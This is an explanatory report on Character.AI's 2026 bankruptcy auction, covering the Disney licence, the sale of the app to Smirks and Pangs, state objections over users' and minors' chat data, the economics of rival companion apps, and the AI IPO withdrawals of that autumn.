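The bank that Character.AI hired in August 2025 looked for a buyer and new financing at the same time. Dunayer, who later became the company's banker, told the court that the bank approached about 28 parties, mostly investment firms and companies that might have combined the app with their own business. Only one made a proposal, and the company decided it was not "actionable", meaning it could not realistically be carried out. Published accounts of his declaration do not give the bidder's name, the price or the company's reason for that decision.

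The company had some reason to hope for a large investment when the search began. PYMNTS calculated that a $1 billion valuation would be 33 times the company's annual revenue at the time, roughly the same multiple as for other AI apps. No published account mentions a firm offer of new capital, although the one unusable proposal could have been for financing rather than a purchase.

After the first bank's engagement ended in August 2026, the company approached possible partners itself while trying to raise revenue and cut costs. In September, while negotiating with Disney and one other party, it hired Dunayer's firm, which the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* identifies as Houlihan Lokey.

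The auction is a rough test of Dunayer's claim that lawsuits and regulators had put buyers off. None of the 28 parties made a usable offer outside bankruptcy, where a buyer might have inherited the lawsuits. Seven weeks after the filing, when a buyer could hope to avoid them, two bidders each offered more than $20 million in cash for the app.

That result supports Dunayer, but more than the lawsuits had changed. The company had cut its costs and roughly doubled its revenue since July 2025, and it was probably asking for much less. An investment firm that refused to pay hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 might have paid $25 million even with the lawsuits attached. The price the first bank sought is not public, so the effect of the lawsuits cannot be separated from the effect of the price.

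### What Disney gets for $20 million

Disney is buying a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property for $20 million. The $7.5 million it paid before the bankruptcy counts towards that price, so it owes another $12.5 million when the deal closes.

The licence covers code for training models and making them safer, but not finished models or user data, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the Pakistani technology site Paktechstan.

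Disney has not said publicly why it wanted only a licence, but a licence suits a company that was hiring most of Character.AI's staff. They know the code and can keep using it under the licence. Without one, Disney could have faced accusations that its new staff had brought Character.AI's trade secrets with them.

If Disney had bought the app, it would have taken on a business that was losing millions of dollars a month and a dispute with dozens of states over child safety. A year earlier, Disney's lawyers had complained that harmful chats with unauthorised Disney characters could damage its brand. As a family entertainment company, Disney had little reason to take responsibility for the app's other characters too.

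The $20 million also pays for "certain Company claims", which are legal rights that Character.AI holds against others. The company's announcement does not list them. A buyer in a bankruptcy sometimes purchases claims that the estate could otherwise bring against it. These claims might concern Disney's hiring of the staff or the payment Disney made shortly before the filing, but that is a guess.

Disney's price is less than 1% of the $2.7 billion that Google reportedly paid in 2024. The two prices are not directly comparable, because Google's also covered hiring the founders and some of their researchers, while Disney is paying its recruits separately. Character.AI's technology had probably lost value too, since by 2026 the company mostly adapted models that anybody could download.

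Disney won the licence at its opening price, so the auction did not raise the value of that part of the company.

### How the app's price rose

The judge's order of 4 November gave the company ten days to name a separate stalking horse bidder for everything Disney did not want. On 5 November the company filed a blank contract for such a buyer, with no price or list of assets (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The buyer would take the assets "as is" and could not cite investigations by attorneys general as grounds for claiming that the business had materially worsened.

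On 14 November, Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as its opening bidder, one day after the bidder was registered in Delaware. Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. The bid covered the app, the AI models, users' chats and the accounts through which advertising networks paid Character.AI (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*). Advertising brought in about $2.5 million in August, and four months of ad sales at that rate would have equaled the cash offer.

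Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that Smirks and Pangs would receive a $350,000 breakup fee if Character.AI sold the assets to someone else. Such a fee compensates the first bidder for the time and legal expenses of preparing an offer that rivals then use as their starting point. The fee was 3.5% of the cash price, so a rival would have to bid at least $350,000 more to leave creditors better off.

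The company tried to keep the investor behind Smirks and Pangs secret, arguing in a 19 November filing that disclosure could reveal the investor's strategy and hurt its ability to compete in AI. The judge approved the opening bid on 24 November on condition that the company name the backer, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Giella reported that the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog and a privacy expert appointed for the case then withdrew their objections to the bidder.

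Faisal reported that Octave Fund I, a venture fund managed by Octave Advisors, owns all of Smirks and Pangs. Investors often set up a new company for a single purchase, so the company's recent creation is not suspicious in itself. The structure matters to users and regulators because someone who sued the new owner over the app could normally collect only from Smirks and Pangs, not from the fund's other investments.

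The auction took place on 1 December, and the company announced the results the next day.

| Bidder | Assets | Opening bid | Final bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disney | Licence and certain claims | $20 million | $20 million |
| Smirks and Pangs | App, brand, models and other assets | $10 million in cash plus assumed liabilities | $24.7 million in cash, over $32 million in total |
| Immersive Holdings (backup) | Same as Smirks and Pangs | Not public | $22.5 million plus non-cash consideration |

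The company's announcement gives only the total of more than $32 million. The $24.7 million cash figure comes from Faisal and from The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The difference, at least $7.3 million, is probably mostly debts that the buyer has agreed to pay. The sale includes 58 contracts for servers and AI infrastructure, and a buyer that takes over a bankrupt company's contracts usually has to make sure any overdue bills are paid.

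Competition probably explains much of the increase in the cash offered, from $10 million to $24.7 million. Immersive Holdings bid only $2.2 million less than the winner, so the final price did not depend on one unusually optimistic investor. Only Faisal's article gives the amount of Immersive's bid. Immersive can buy the app if Smirks and Pangs fails to complete the purchase.

### How the price compares with the old valuation and the debts

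The two winning bids total about 5% of the $1 billion at which investors valued the company in March 2023. This comparison slightly exaggerates the fall, because the valuation covered the whole company, including its cash, while the buyers are paying for selected assets that exclude the cash. Adding the $59.4 million in cash raises the total to about 11%.

The app's price was also low compared with its revenue. Smirks and Pangs is paying about half a year's revenue at August's rate. A buyer would have paid 33 years' revenue at the $1 billion valuation that PYMNTS considered.

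A buyer had good reason to pay so little, because the app's costs exceeded its revenue. If the app kept losing $8.5 million a month, the new owner would within three months lose as much as it had paid in cash. The losses could be smaller if it leaves the old lawsuits behind, as it hopes to, but it will need to replace most of the staff who went to Disney.

For creditors, the sale price is only part of the money available. A rough estimate, assuming both deals close on 31 December and losses continue at August's rate, looks like this:

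| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash on 12 October | $59.4 million |
| Cash from Smirks and Pangs | $24.7 million |
| Remaining payment from Disney | $12.5 million |
| Losses from 12 October to 31 December | about –$22.4 million |
| Cash left before paying old debts | about $74 million |

The actual amount could be higher because the payroll has shrunk, or lower because the case requires expensive advisers. The company estimated its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million. If they are near $50 million, there may be enough to pay everyone. If court judgments push them well above $100 million, ordinary creditors will receive only part of what they are owed.

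By the same estimate, if the company had kept losing money until May instead of filing in October, the $59.4 million would have been gone, leaving no cash to run an auction. Selling the same assets for the same price would then have left creditors with about $37 million at most.

### How the states opposed the sale

Attorneys general objected at almost every stage of the sale. The coalition grew slightly as the case went on.

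| Date | What they filed | Number of attorneys general |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October | Notice asking for protections in any sale | 40, from 39 states and Washington, D.C. |
| 23 October | Objection to the auction rules | 40 |
| 11 November | Objection to Disney's licence | More than 40; sources differ |
| 20 November | Objection to the sale to Smirks and Pangs | 42, from 41 states and Washington, D.C. |

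In their October notice, the attorneys general asked the court to protect children and consumers whoever bought the business, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). They did not oppose every possible sale, but they set nine conditions. The judge indicated on 30 October that he would overrule their objections to the auction rules, and he approved the rules on 4 November. Rijo found that the company's blank contract of 5 November included none of the nine conditions.

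The date and size of the objection to Disney's licence are uncertain. Giella dates it to 11 November. *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026), a release by Oregon's justice department on 23 November, places it "earlier this week" and gives its size as at least 42 states plus Washington, D.C.

The objection of 20 November concerned more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The buyer would receive users' private chats, IP addresses and other data. Some users had told "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders. The data also included risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it had flagged, according to Constantin's *Character.AI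 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (2026).

The attorneys general cited the company's privacy policy: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." They argued that state law barred the sale of chats that users had written as minors or that contained sensitive information. They also asked the judge to reject Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder and refuse its breakup fee. Four days later, he approved the bidder once the company agreed to name its backer.

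### What the November contract would have allowed

Smirks and Pangs signed its contract on 16 November. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the contract required a court order allowing users' data to move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". The order also had to free the buyer from liability for anything that happened in chats before the sale closed, and it could not impose duties the buyer had not accepted.

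In the contract, Character.AI made several promises to the buyer about user consent, age checks and its dealings with attorneys general, but these would expire when the sale closed. If one later proved false, the buyer would generally have no claim against Character.AI. Users could not rely on the promises either, because they were between the two companies.

The buyer made no commitment about how it would handle privacy or safety after the sale. Duncan warned in a release that the buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete their data. The attorneys general also objected that it could resell the data. Privacy laws would still apply to the buyer, but users would lose the extra protection in the policy they had agreed to.

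Bankruptcy law gives personal data some protection. If a company's privacy policy forbids it to transfer such data, the court generally has to consider a report from an independent consumer privacy ombudsman before approving a sale that would violate the policy. The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, appointed Lucy Thomson to this role on 18 November, according to a timeline in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026). The ombudsman advises the judge but cannot block a sale.

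### The exclusion of minors' accounts

The company said on 2 December that it would not transfer under-18 users' accounts or the associated data to Smirks and Pangs. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, it also denied that it was selling user data to a "data buyer". Adults' information would move with the app so that they could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories.

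This met one of the states' main demands, at least for users the company knows to be minors. The company did not explain in its announcement how it will identify them. If it relies on the ages users gave at sign-up, the chats of teenagers who claimed to be adults will still go to the buyer. Another difficulty is that the states also objected to selling chats that users wrote as minors, even if those users have since turned 18.

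The announcement also does not say what will happen to the excluded data. Character.AI could delete it, but the families suing the company and the states investigating it may need some of the data as evidence. If the data is kept, a bankrupt company with few employees and little money would have to store it securely after the app is sold.

Leaving out minors' accounts does not remove what the company's models may have learned from their chats. Jones argues that models can retain personal information from their training data and that deleting the chats does not prove the models no longer contain it. In their November filing, the attorneys general asked the court to also exclude models trained on sensitive data.

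They cited earlier Federal Trade Commission cases. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy models built with personal information collected from children under 13 through its Kurbo programme. The photo app Everalbum had to destroy models trained on biometric data. Those orders show that such a remedy exists, but the bankruptcy judge may not apply it, because they followed cases about how the companies had collected or used data, and he has to decide whether to approve a sale.

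### How privacy terms affect the price

Restrictions on data can reduce what a buyer is willing to pay, but excluding minors' accounts probably had little effect on the price. Teenagers could no longer use open-ended chat, so most of their accounts brought in little revenue, and their data would have exposed a buyer to more legal risk. The cash price for the app more than doubled between November and December, even though the final terms excluded these accounts. The exclusion clearly did not ruin the sale, though competition among buyers may have hidden a small reduction in the price.

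A duty to honour deletion requests would probably also cost little, because most active users want to keep their characters and chats. Requiring every user to agree before the data moved would cost more. Active users could consent the next time they opened the app, but many people with abandoned accounts would never respond, and the buyer would lose their old chats and perhaps the chance to win them back.

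The value of the old chats depends on what the buyer wants to do with them. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* calls user data the main asset left for creditors and points out that long, emotional conversations are useful for training chatbots. That probably overstates the archive's value, because the buyer is also getting a well-known brand, working models and an app that recently earned $5.3 million a month. But a ban on reselling the old chats or training on them would matter to a bidder that had planned to do either.

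Excluding the models would be the most expensive restriction. Character.AI had adapted open-weight models to play characters. A buyer could download the originals but would have to repeat the adaptation with other data. Until it finished, users might get worse replies, and some would leave. A bidder would therefore either offer much less or withdraw.

Stricter terms can also make bids more certain. An investor that knows exactly which data it may use has less reason to discount its offer for a future fight with 42 attorneys general. The release from liability for past chats also removes a risk that the buyer cannot measure.

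Creditors' and users' interests partly conflict. Any money that creditors lose because of stricter privacy terms comes out of the fund that also has to pay successful claims of harm. Kentucky and Pennsylvania are listed among the company's largest creditors, but they are also asking for terms that could lower the price. Accepting a lower price may be reasonable for a state whose main aim is to change how the app treats children.

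### What the judge still has to decide

As of 6 December, Judge Shannon had approved the auction rules and the opening bidders, but neither sale. The company first expected a hearing on 3 and 4 December, then moved it to 7 and 8 December. It plans to complete both deals around 31 December, which is also the deadline in the November contract with Smirks and Pangs. A long delay could therefore require that buyer's agreement or let it withdraw.

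The judge can approve the sales, reject them or ask the parties to change the terms. Smirks and Pangs could withdraw if the judge adds duties it has not accepted and the condition in its November contract is still in force. Immersive Holdings would then have the right to buy the app, but it might object to the same duties. If neither bought the app, the company would have to find another buyer or shut it down.

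## Do other companion-chatbot companies make money?

At least one other company appears to make money. Scatter Lab, a South Korean company whose app Zeta lets people write stories with AI characters, reported three profitable quarters in 2025. MiniMax, a much larger Chinese company, lost $358 million in the first half of 2026. The companies behind the American apps Chai and Replika claim strong sales, but neither has published accounts showing a profit.

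Spending on companion apps was rising when Character.AI failed. PYMNTS put the apps' mobile revenue at $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier. Character.AI accounted for little of this, since even at its record August rate it would have earned about $16 million in a quarter.

### How the companies compare

The table converts revenue, costs and losses to monthly amounts. A dash marks a missing figure.

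| Company | Users | Share who pay | Revenue per month | Cost of providing the service | Result per month | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, 2026 | 12 million a month | 2.3–3.3% (estimate) | $5.3 million | $7.0 million (compute only) | Loss of $8–9 million | Sworn declaration |
| MiniMax, first half of 2026 | 27.6 million a month (2025) | about 6% (2025) | $19.4 million, including $7.1 million from consumer products | $16.0 million | Loss of $59.7 million | Stock exchange filings, unaudited for 2026 |
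| Scatter Lab (Zeta), 2025 | 1.1 million a month | – | – | – | Operating profit of 17% of revenue | Press report of company figures |
| Chai, 2026 | over 10 million a year | – | $5.8–8.3 million | – | – | Company claims |
| Replika, 2023–24 | 2 million active | 25% | about $1.2 million (outside estimate) | – | – | Company claims and an estimate |

MiniMax's costs and loss are for the whole company, which also sells AI models to businesses. Replika's user figures are three years old, so they show how a different pricing model can work but not how the company is doing now.

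### Why MiniMax loses so much

MiniMax runs the companion app Talkie and its Chinese counterpart, Xingye. Its figures are the most reliable of the four rivals' because it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and must publish accounts. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives revenue of $79 million for 2025. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives revenue of $116.6 million for those six months, more than in all of 2025.

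Consumer products brought in $42.6 million of that, twice as much as a year earlier. This category includes the companion apps and other products, such as the video generator Hailuo AI, so the companion apps earned less than the $7.1 million a month in the table.

MiniMax had 17.9% of its revenue left after paying the direct costs of its services, up from 12.1% a year earlier. But it spent $296.9 million on research and development, including cloud computing to train new models. Character.AI had given up that kind of training by 2025.

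MiniMax would have lost money even without its research spending. Its gross profit of $20.8 million did not cover the $57.2 million it spent on sales and administration. The gap was about $6 million a month, not far below Character.AI's entire loss in August. The results do not show how much of that gap came from the companion apps.

MiniMax could afford these losses because it had $1.32 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Excluding share-based pay and some other items, it lost about $49 million a month, so the money would last more than two years at that rate. Character.AI lost far less each month but had only about seven months of cash when it filed for bankruptcy.

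MiniMax and Character.AI had similar trouble earning money from their many free users. In its listing document, MiniMax reported an average of 27.6 million monthly users across its consumer products in the first nine months of 2025. Those products earned about $3.5 million a month in the first half of that year, or roughly 13 cents per user per month. Character.AI earned about 12 cents per user in July 2025.

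A larger share of MiniMax's users paid, but each paid little. The company had about 1.77 million paying users in those nine months, up from 650,300 in 2024. That is 6.4% of the monthly audience, but the count probably includes everyone who paid at least once in the period, so the share paying in any one month would be lower. S&P Global (2026) put revenue per paying user at $22 for 2025, while a year of Character.AI's subscription cost about $120.

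S&P Global reported analyst forecasts that MiniMax would bring in $40 per paying user and about $123 million in consumer revenue in 2026. MiniMax had reached just over a third of that revenue by the end of June, so its second-half sales would have to be nearly double its first-half sales to meet the forecast.

### How Zeta reports a profit

Zeta is the best evidence that a companion app can cover its costs. Financial News (2025), a South Korean business newspaper, reported in July 2025 that Zeta's maker, Scatter Lab, had been profitable for three quarters, with an operating margin (the share of revenue left after running costs, before interest and tax) of 17%. A year later, Edaily's *한 달 40시간 푹 빠졌다”… 챗GPT 누르고 네이버웹툰 턱밑까지 온 ‘제타’* (2026) still described Zeta as a leading example of a profitable generative AI service. Both reports appear to rely on the company's own figures.

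Zeta's users also chat a lot, averaging 40 hours a month, or about 80 minutes a day, according to Edaily. Heavy use is a common explanation for Character.AI's losses, but Zeta's reported profit suggests that a companion chatbot can be heavily used and still make money.

By a rough calculation, such use can pay for itself. Character.AI's compute probably cost a few cents per hour of chat. At three cents, 40 hours would cost $1.20. In Japan, Zeta earned more than 1.1 billion won (about $750,000) in December 2025 and had over 200,000 daily users at the end of the month, according to Digital Today (2026). That is a little under $4 a month per daily user. Zeta's margin depends on its own computing costs and on how many people use it only occasionally, but the revenue is large enough to make a profit plausible.

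Financial News credited Scatter Lab's profitability partly to its own language model, Spotwrite-1. A company that buys replies from another developer pays that developer's markup on top of the computing cost. Avoiding that markup explains Zeta's advantage over apps that buy replies, but less of its advantage over Character.AI, which also ran models itself on rented servers.

Zeta's audience may matter more. Its main markets, South Korea and Japan, are rich countries, while Character.AI had users all over the world, many of whom probably could not afford its subscription. Zeta also had only about 1.1 million monthly users in mid-2025, so it did not need to serve tens of millions of non-paying users.

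Another South Korean company, Wrtn, has grown quickly. Its character app brought in $7.2 million a month in revenue by August 2026, more than Character.AI's entire business, according to Sacra's *CHAI's Inference Infrastructure Advantage*. Sacra gives no profit figure for the app, so this shows demand but doesn't establish that the app is profitable.

### How much do Chai's and Replika's claims prove?

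Chai may have earned more than Character.AI from a smaller audience. On its website, Chai claims $70 million in annual revenue for 2026. In a July press release, Chai (2026) put its annual recurring revenue at $100 million. Companies usually calculate that figure by multiplying a recent month's subscription income by 12, so it can be higher than what they earn in a year. The two claims may come from different months of a growing business.

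The job site Simplify's *Chai Research* reports that Chai claimed over 10 million users in twelve months and more than 1 million daily users. If all 10 million had used the app every month, the lower revenue claim would mean about 58 cents per user, compared with 44 cents at Character.AI. Chai's monthly audience was surely smaller, so its revenue per user would be higher.

Chai's main weakness may be its dependence on Apple. Chai said in July that Apple was reviewing its app, and Simplify reported that the iPhone version was gone from the App Store by October. Chai moved to the web and let customers keep their chats and subscriptions. Its claimed revenue does not show how many new customers it will lose without the App Store.

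Replika reported an unusually high share of paying users. It claimed 2 million active users and 500,000 paying subscribers, according to *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (Kahn, 2023). By that count, three-quarters of active users were not subscribers, although Sacra calls Replika's model "subscription-only".

There is no firm revenue figure for Replika. GetLatka, a database of software companies, estimates $14 million in 2024, while other estimates are much higher. GetLatka also claims that Replika never took venture capital, but NeuronFeed lists about $11.2 million raised from investors, including Khosla Ventures. Replika has survived for years on little outside money, which suggests that it either made a profit or had small losses.

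### Which choices make a difference?

Charging early can make a small app more valuable than a large one. At Character.AI's price of $9.99 a month, an app with Replika's 2 million users and 500,000 subscribers would take in about $5 million a month before app-store fees, nearly as much as Character.AI earned from 12 million people. Computing would cost about $1.2 million at Character.AI's average of 58 cents per user, or about $3.5 million if the app's users chatted three times as much.

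The result depends on the price people actually pay. If GetLatka's revenue estimate and Replika's earlier subscriber count are both right, each subscriber brought in only about $28 a year. At that rate, the same app would earn about $1.2 million a month, just enough to pay for computing at Character.AI's average cost. It would also attract fewer users than a free app.

Smaller models reduce the cost of each reply. Chai introduced its own 6-billion-parameter model in early 2023, when it said open-source models no longer met its users' needs. The computation for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters the model uses, so a model that size needs about a quarter as much as the Qwen model Character.AI adopted, which uses 22 billion parameters for each token.

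Chai said its model increased engagement by 10%, so a small model tuned for conversation was good enough for many of its users at the time. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* also credits Chai's growth partly to smaller models. Chai has since built a system with thousands of GPUs and hundreds of models, according to company claims reported by Sacra. Owning GPUs can be cheaper than renting them, but the owner has to pay for them even when fewer people are chatting.

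Limits on free messages can reduce losses on free users without eliminating them. A free Character.AI user brought in about 21 cents a month from ads and cost up to 58 cents in compute. Halving free chatting would have saved the company up to about $2 million a month if ad revenue had fallen by the same proportion, but each free user would still have cost more than they brought in. Limits help more if they persuade people to subscribe, but some will leave for a free rival instead.

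Charging for extra use can bring income closer to cost, because a flat subscription brings in the same amount from someone who chats for ten minutes a day as from someone who chats for five hours. MiniMax offers token-based purchases in its apps as well as subscriptions and advertising, so heavy users can pay more.

Some adults may also pay for sexual content, but none of these companies reports that revenue separately. Replika has sold romantic features to adult subscribers. In February 2023 it removed erotic role play, then restored it for existing users the next month after many protested. The protests show that some customers cared a lot about the feature, but not that it made the company profitable. NeuronFeed reports that by 2026 Replika had repositioned itself as a wellness and emotional support app.

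An app that sells sexual content has to keep children out. Checking the ages of only the people who want to buy it would limit the expense. If each check costs $1, that would be about a tenth of the first month's $9.99 fee. The larger risk is that an app store or payment company refuses to work with the app, which could cut off most of its income at once.

### Is companionship only a feature of larger chatbots?

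Koebler draws the broadest conclusion, treating Character.AI's bankruptcy as evidence that the economics of AI do not work. Character.AI's accounts support that conclusion for its own business, which combined free chat with high costs. MiniMax's losses also fit it, but Zeta's reported profit does not.

A narrower argument is that companionship belongs inside a general chatbot, because the chatbot's owner can afford to run it at a loss. Sacra's *Platforms vs Relationship-First Companion Apps* estimates that OpenAI's annualised revenue reached $25 billion by February 2026. If a companion feature lost money at the rate Character.AI did in August, it would cost OpenAI about $100 million a year, or 0.4% of that revenue. An independent company with the same loss would have to keep finding new investors.

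General chatbots also have more ways to reach people. Liu reported that Yang Zhilin, founder of the Chinese AI company Moonshot, compared ChatGPT with Character.AI in November 2024. Yang thought ChatGPT had gone some way towards showing that an AI app could have mass appeal, while Character.AI had gathered many users early but struggled to attract people beyond its original audience. Moonshot makes a general chatbot, so he had a commercial interest in that view.

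MiniMax's results partly support the argument. Business services grew from 30% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 63% a year later. But consumer revenue doubled over the same period, so MiniMax was not giving up on consumers. The company as a whole was also losing money, so it relied on investors to cover its losses and could not count on profits from business customers to pay for its companion apps.

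People were still spending more on specialist apps in early 2026, years after ChatGPT became popular, which is the main evidence that general assistants aren't replacing them. Edaily reported that Zeta had overtaken ChatGPT and was approaching Naver Webtoon, a leading comics app, apparently in the time people spent on it. Someone who wants to continue a long story with a particular character may prefer an app with a large library of characters to a general assistant.

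Some newer companies sell companionship as their main product. Born makes Pengu, a virtual pet that people can raise together, and earns money from VIP passes, virtual goods and other in-app purchases. Sacra expects such products to coexist with companion features from large platforms. That seems more plausible than a market with room only for general chatbots, but such a market would favour apps whose users will pay for something they cannot easily get elsewhere.

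Character.AI was between these models, with an audience large enough to require heavy spending on computing but no other business to pay for it. Most of its users could also leave without losing anything they had bought.

### What do the new laws cost?

Laws on companion chatbots add costs for every company, but they came too late to explain why Character.AI was losing money. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Both applied to Character.AI before it filed for bankruptcy.

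| Law | Main duties | Possible penalties |
|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services; tell users at the start of a chat, and every three hours during long ones, that they are not talking to a person | Up to $15,000 a day, sought by the attorney general |
| California's SB 243 | Tell users the chatbot is artificial if they might otherwise be misled; publish and follow a procedure for handling suicidal content; remind known minors every three hours to take a break; take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit material from them | An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees |

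Starting in July 2027, California will also require annual reports to its suicide prevention office. The app's new owner would have to file them if the sale goes through.

Most of the required notices are cheap to add, and Character.AI already had similar ones. Its ban on open-ended chat for minors also predated California's law, so the law's extra duties for minors could apply to fewer of its conversations. Reliably detecting suicidal thoughts costs more, because people discuss them indirectly and a story can include them when the user isn't in danger.

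The right to sue could cost companies much more. For example, if 10,000 people each proved a single violation and an injury under the California law, they would be entitled to at least $10 million. Proving injury could be difficult, but the risk might lead a buyer to demand a lower price even if the safety features were cheap.

Robo Rhythms' *AI Companion Apps Crossed $120M in Revenue. April 2026 Market Breakdown* (2026) reports that five more states were passing new laws that spring. The blog is a weak source because it puts the whole market's 2025 revenue at about $120 million, less than PYMNTS reports for the following quarter alone. Any of these laws that take effect after 2026 would affect Character.AI's buyer rather than the bankrupt company.

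Companies can also face penalties under older laws. In April 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's owner, Luka, about €5 million over its handling of personal data and its age checks, NeuronFeed reported. That was more than a third of a year's revenue by GetLatka's estimate. Luka was fined even though Replika's terms required users to be adults.

Compliance is generally a bigger burden for small companies, because a safety system costs about as much to design for 1 million users as for 10 million. If the system cost $1 million a year to run, that would be about 1.6% of Character.AI's annual revenue at the August 2026 rate, but about 7% for a company with annual revenue of $14 million. The laws may therefore favour large general chatbots, whose owners can spread the cost over many products.

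## Was the collapse part of a wider retreat from AI startups in October 2026?

The collapse was probably not part of a wider retreat from AI startups. Several AI-related companies called off stock-market listings around the time Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, but most of them built data centres or power plants, and none sold chatbots. Character.AI had also spent a year looking for a buyer before the market for listings weakened. Tighter funding may have made a late rescue harder.

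### Which companies called off their listings?

Startup investors usually get their money back through a sale to a larger company or an initial public offering (IPO), in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time. When IPOs fail, investors have reason to be more careful about funding the next startup.

Huxiu's *AI公司的IPO，开始集体踩刹车了* (2026), a Chinese overview published on 14 October, reported that at least four AI-related companies had postponed or withdrawn an IPO in the previous month. Goswami's *AI-related IPOs postponed as investors grow cautious* (2026) added a delay at SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Yang Chen's *黑石AirTrunk推迟15亿美元REIT IPO*, an article on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, added Vitro, the data centre business of a Philippine telecoms company. Only three of these six cases date from October.

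| Date in 2026 | Company | What it did | Reason given | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 September | Holtec (nuclear power) | Postponed its IPO, then withdrew it on 25 September | Poor market for nuclear companies, partly because of doubts about AI data centres | Not reported |
| 21–22 September | SB Energy (power) | Postponed | Investors balked, according to press reports | Not reported |
| 29 September | Oura (smart rings) | Postponed | Market "uncertainty" | $11 billion in October 2025; sought about $13.5 billion |
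| 9 October | Firmus (AI data centres) | Withdrew | Market volatility | A$15 billion in August 2026; sought A$44 billion |
| Early to mid-October | Vitro (data centres) | Postponed to 2027 | Market conditions and higher interest rates | Not reported |
| 13 October | AirTrunk (data centres) | Postponed, according to unnamed people | Market conditions | Expected about $15 billion for the listed trust |

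Firmus is the closest example of a startup in trouble. It began as a Bitcoin miner in 2019 and now builds data centres for customers such as OpenAI and Meta. Investors valued it at A$1.85 billion in September 2025, and a year later it sought a valuation nearly 24 times as high. But only 42 of its planned 1,000 megawatts were in operation, according to Huxiu.

The bankers tried to save the deal by cutting the share price from A$11 to about A$8.25, according to Australian newspapers cited in AAP's *Hero to zero* (2026). That would still have valued Firmus at A$33 billion, more than twice its August valuation. One fund manager quoted by Yang Chen thought Firmus was worth less than A$10 billion. Firmus said it would look for private money instead, so it could still operate even though it had failed to get a very ambitious price.

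AirTrunk had a different problem, a delayed stock market listing. It is an established data-centre company that Blackstone, a US investment firm, bought in 2024 in a deal worth more than A$24 billion. It planned to put some of its data centres into a trust that would pass the rent on to investors, and to raise about $1.5 billion by listing the trust in Singapore. AsiaOne's *AirTrunk to delay Singapore IPO, WSJ reports* (2026) says AirTrunk still hoped to list the trust by early 2027.

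Investors compare such a trust's yearly payout with the interest on safe government bonds. Ten-year US Treasury bonds paid 5.22% on 13 October. Yang Chen reported that AirTrunk had considered raising its payout from 5.5% to about 6% of the purchase price. Even 6% was only 0.78 percentage points more than the bonds paid, for a riskier investment. Raising the percentage also means accepting a lower price, since a trust that pays out $55 million a year is worth $1 billion at 5.5% but only about $917 million at 6%.

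Oura's connection to AI is weak. It earned about 80% of its revenue from selling rings, and it was already profitable, with sales of $1.21 billion over the previous year. *Smart-ring maker Oura delays $2 billion IPO* (Primack, 2026) reports that investors asked for around five times as many shares as were on offer, but not at the top of the price range. Existing shareholders were selling nearly three-quarters of the shares, so most of the money would have gone to them. *Why Oura really pulled its IPO* (Chittum, 2026) also reports concerns on Wall Street about competition from Apple.

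The two most valuable AI startups do not fit the pattern either. OpenAI ruled out a 2026 IPO before any of these delays and cited safety rather than the market, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). On 21 October, Chittum (2026) described another bad week for listings in *Is Anthropic the IPO market's last hope for 2026?*, but Anthropic's IPO was still expected "in the very near future".

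### Did other AI startups fail that month?

Character.AI is the only prominent AI startup reported to have gone bankrupt, closed or sold itself in distress in October 2026. Small startups often shut down without press coverage, so there were probably others. Character.AI was last valued at $1 billion, in March 2023. It blamed its bankruptcy on high costs, possible legal liabilities and regulators.

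Builder.ai, which sold app development as an AI service, had already gone bankrupt in 2025. Critics accused it of passing off human work as automation and misleading its investors, according to Improve the News' *AI Startup Builder.ai Files for Bankruptcy*. Character.AI had the opposite problem, because its AI did write the replies and the company had to pay for the computing. The voice company Lovo was also in bankruptcy in 2026, with very small listed debts.

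The three bankruptcies have little in common beyond the AI label. They are too few to show a trend, and nothing links any of them to the withdrawn IPOs.

The events of October looked like a wave partly because they came so close together. Firmus withdrew on a Friday, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy the following Monday, and news of AirTrunk's delay broke on Tuesday. *Character.AI just filed for bankruptcy* (Dent, 2026) appeared in Engadget that same Tuesday.

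### The market before and after the filing

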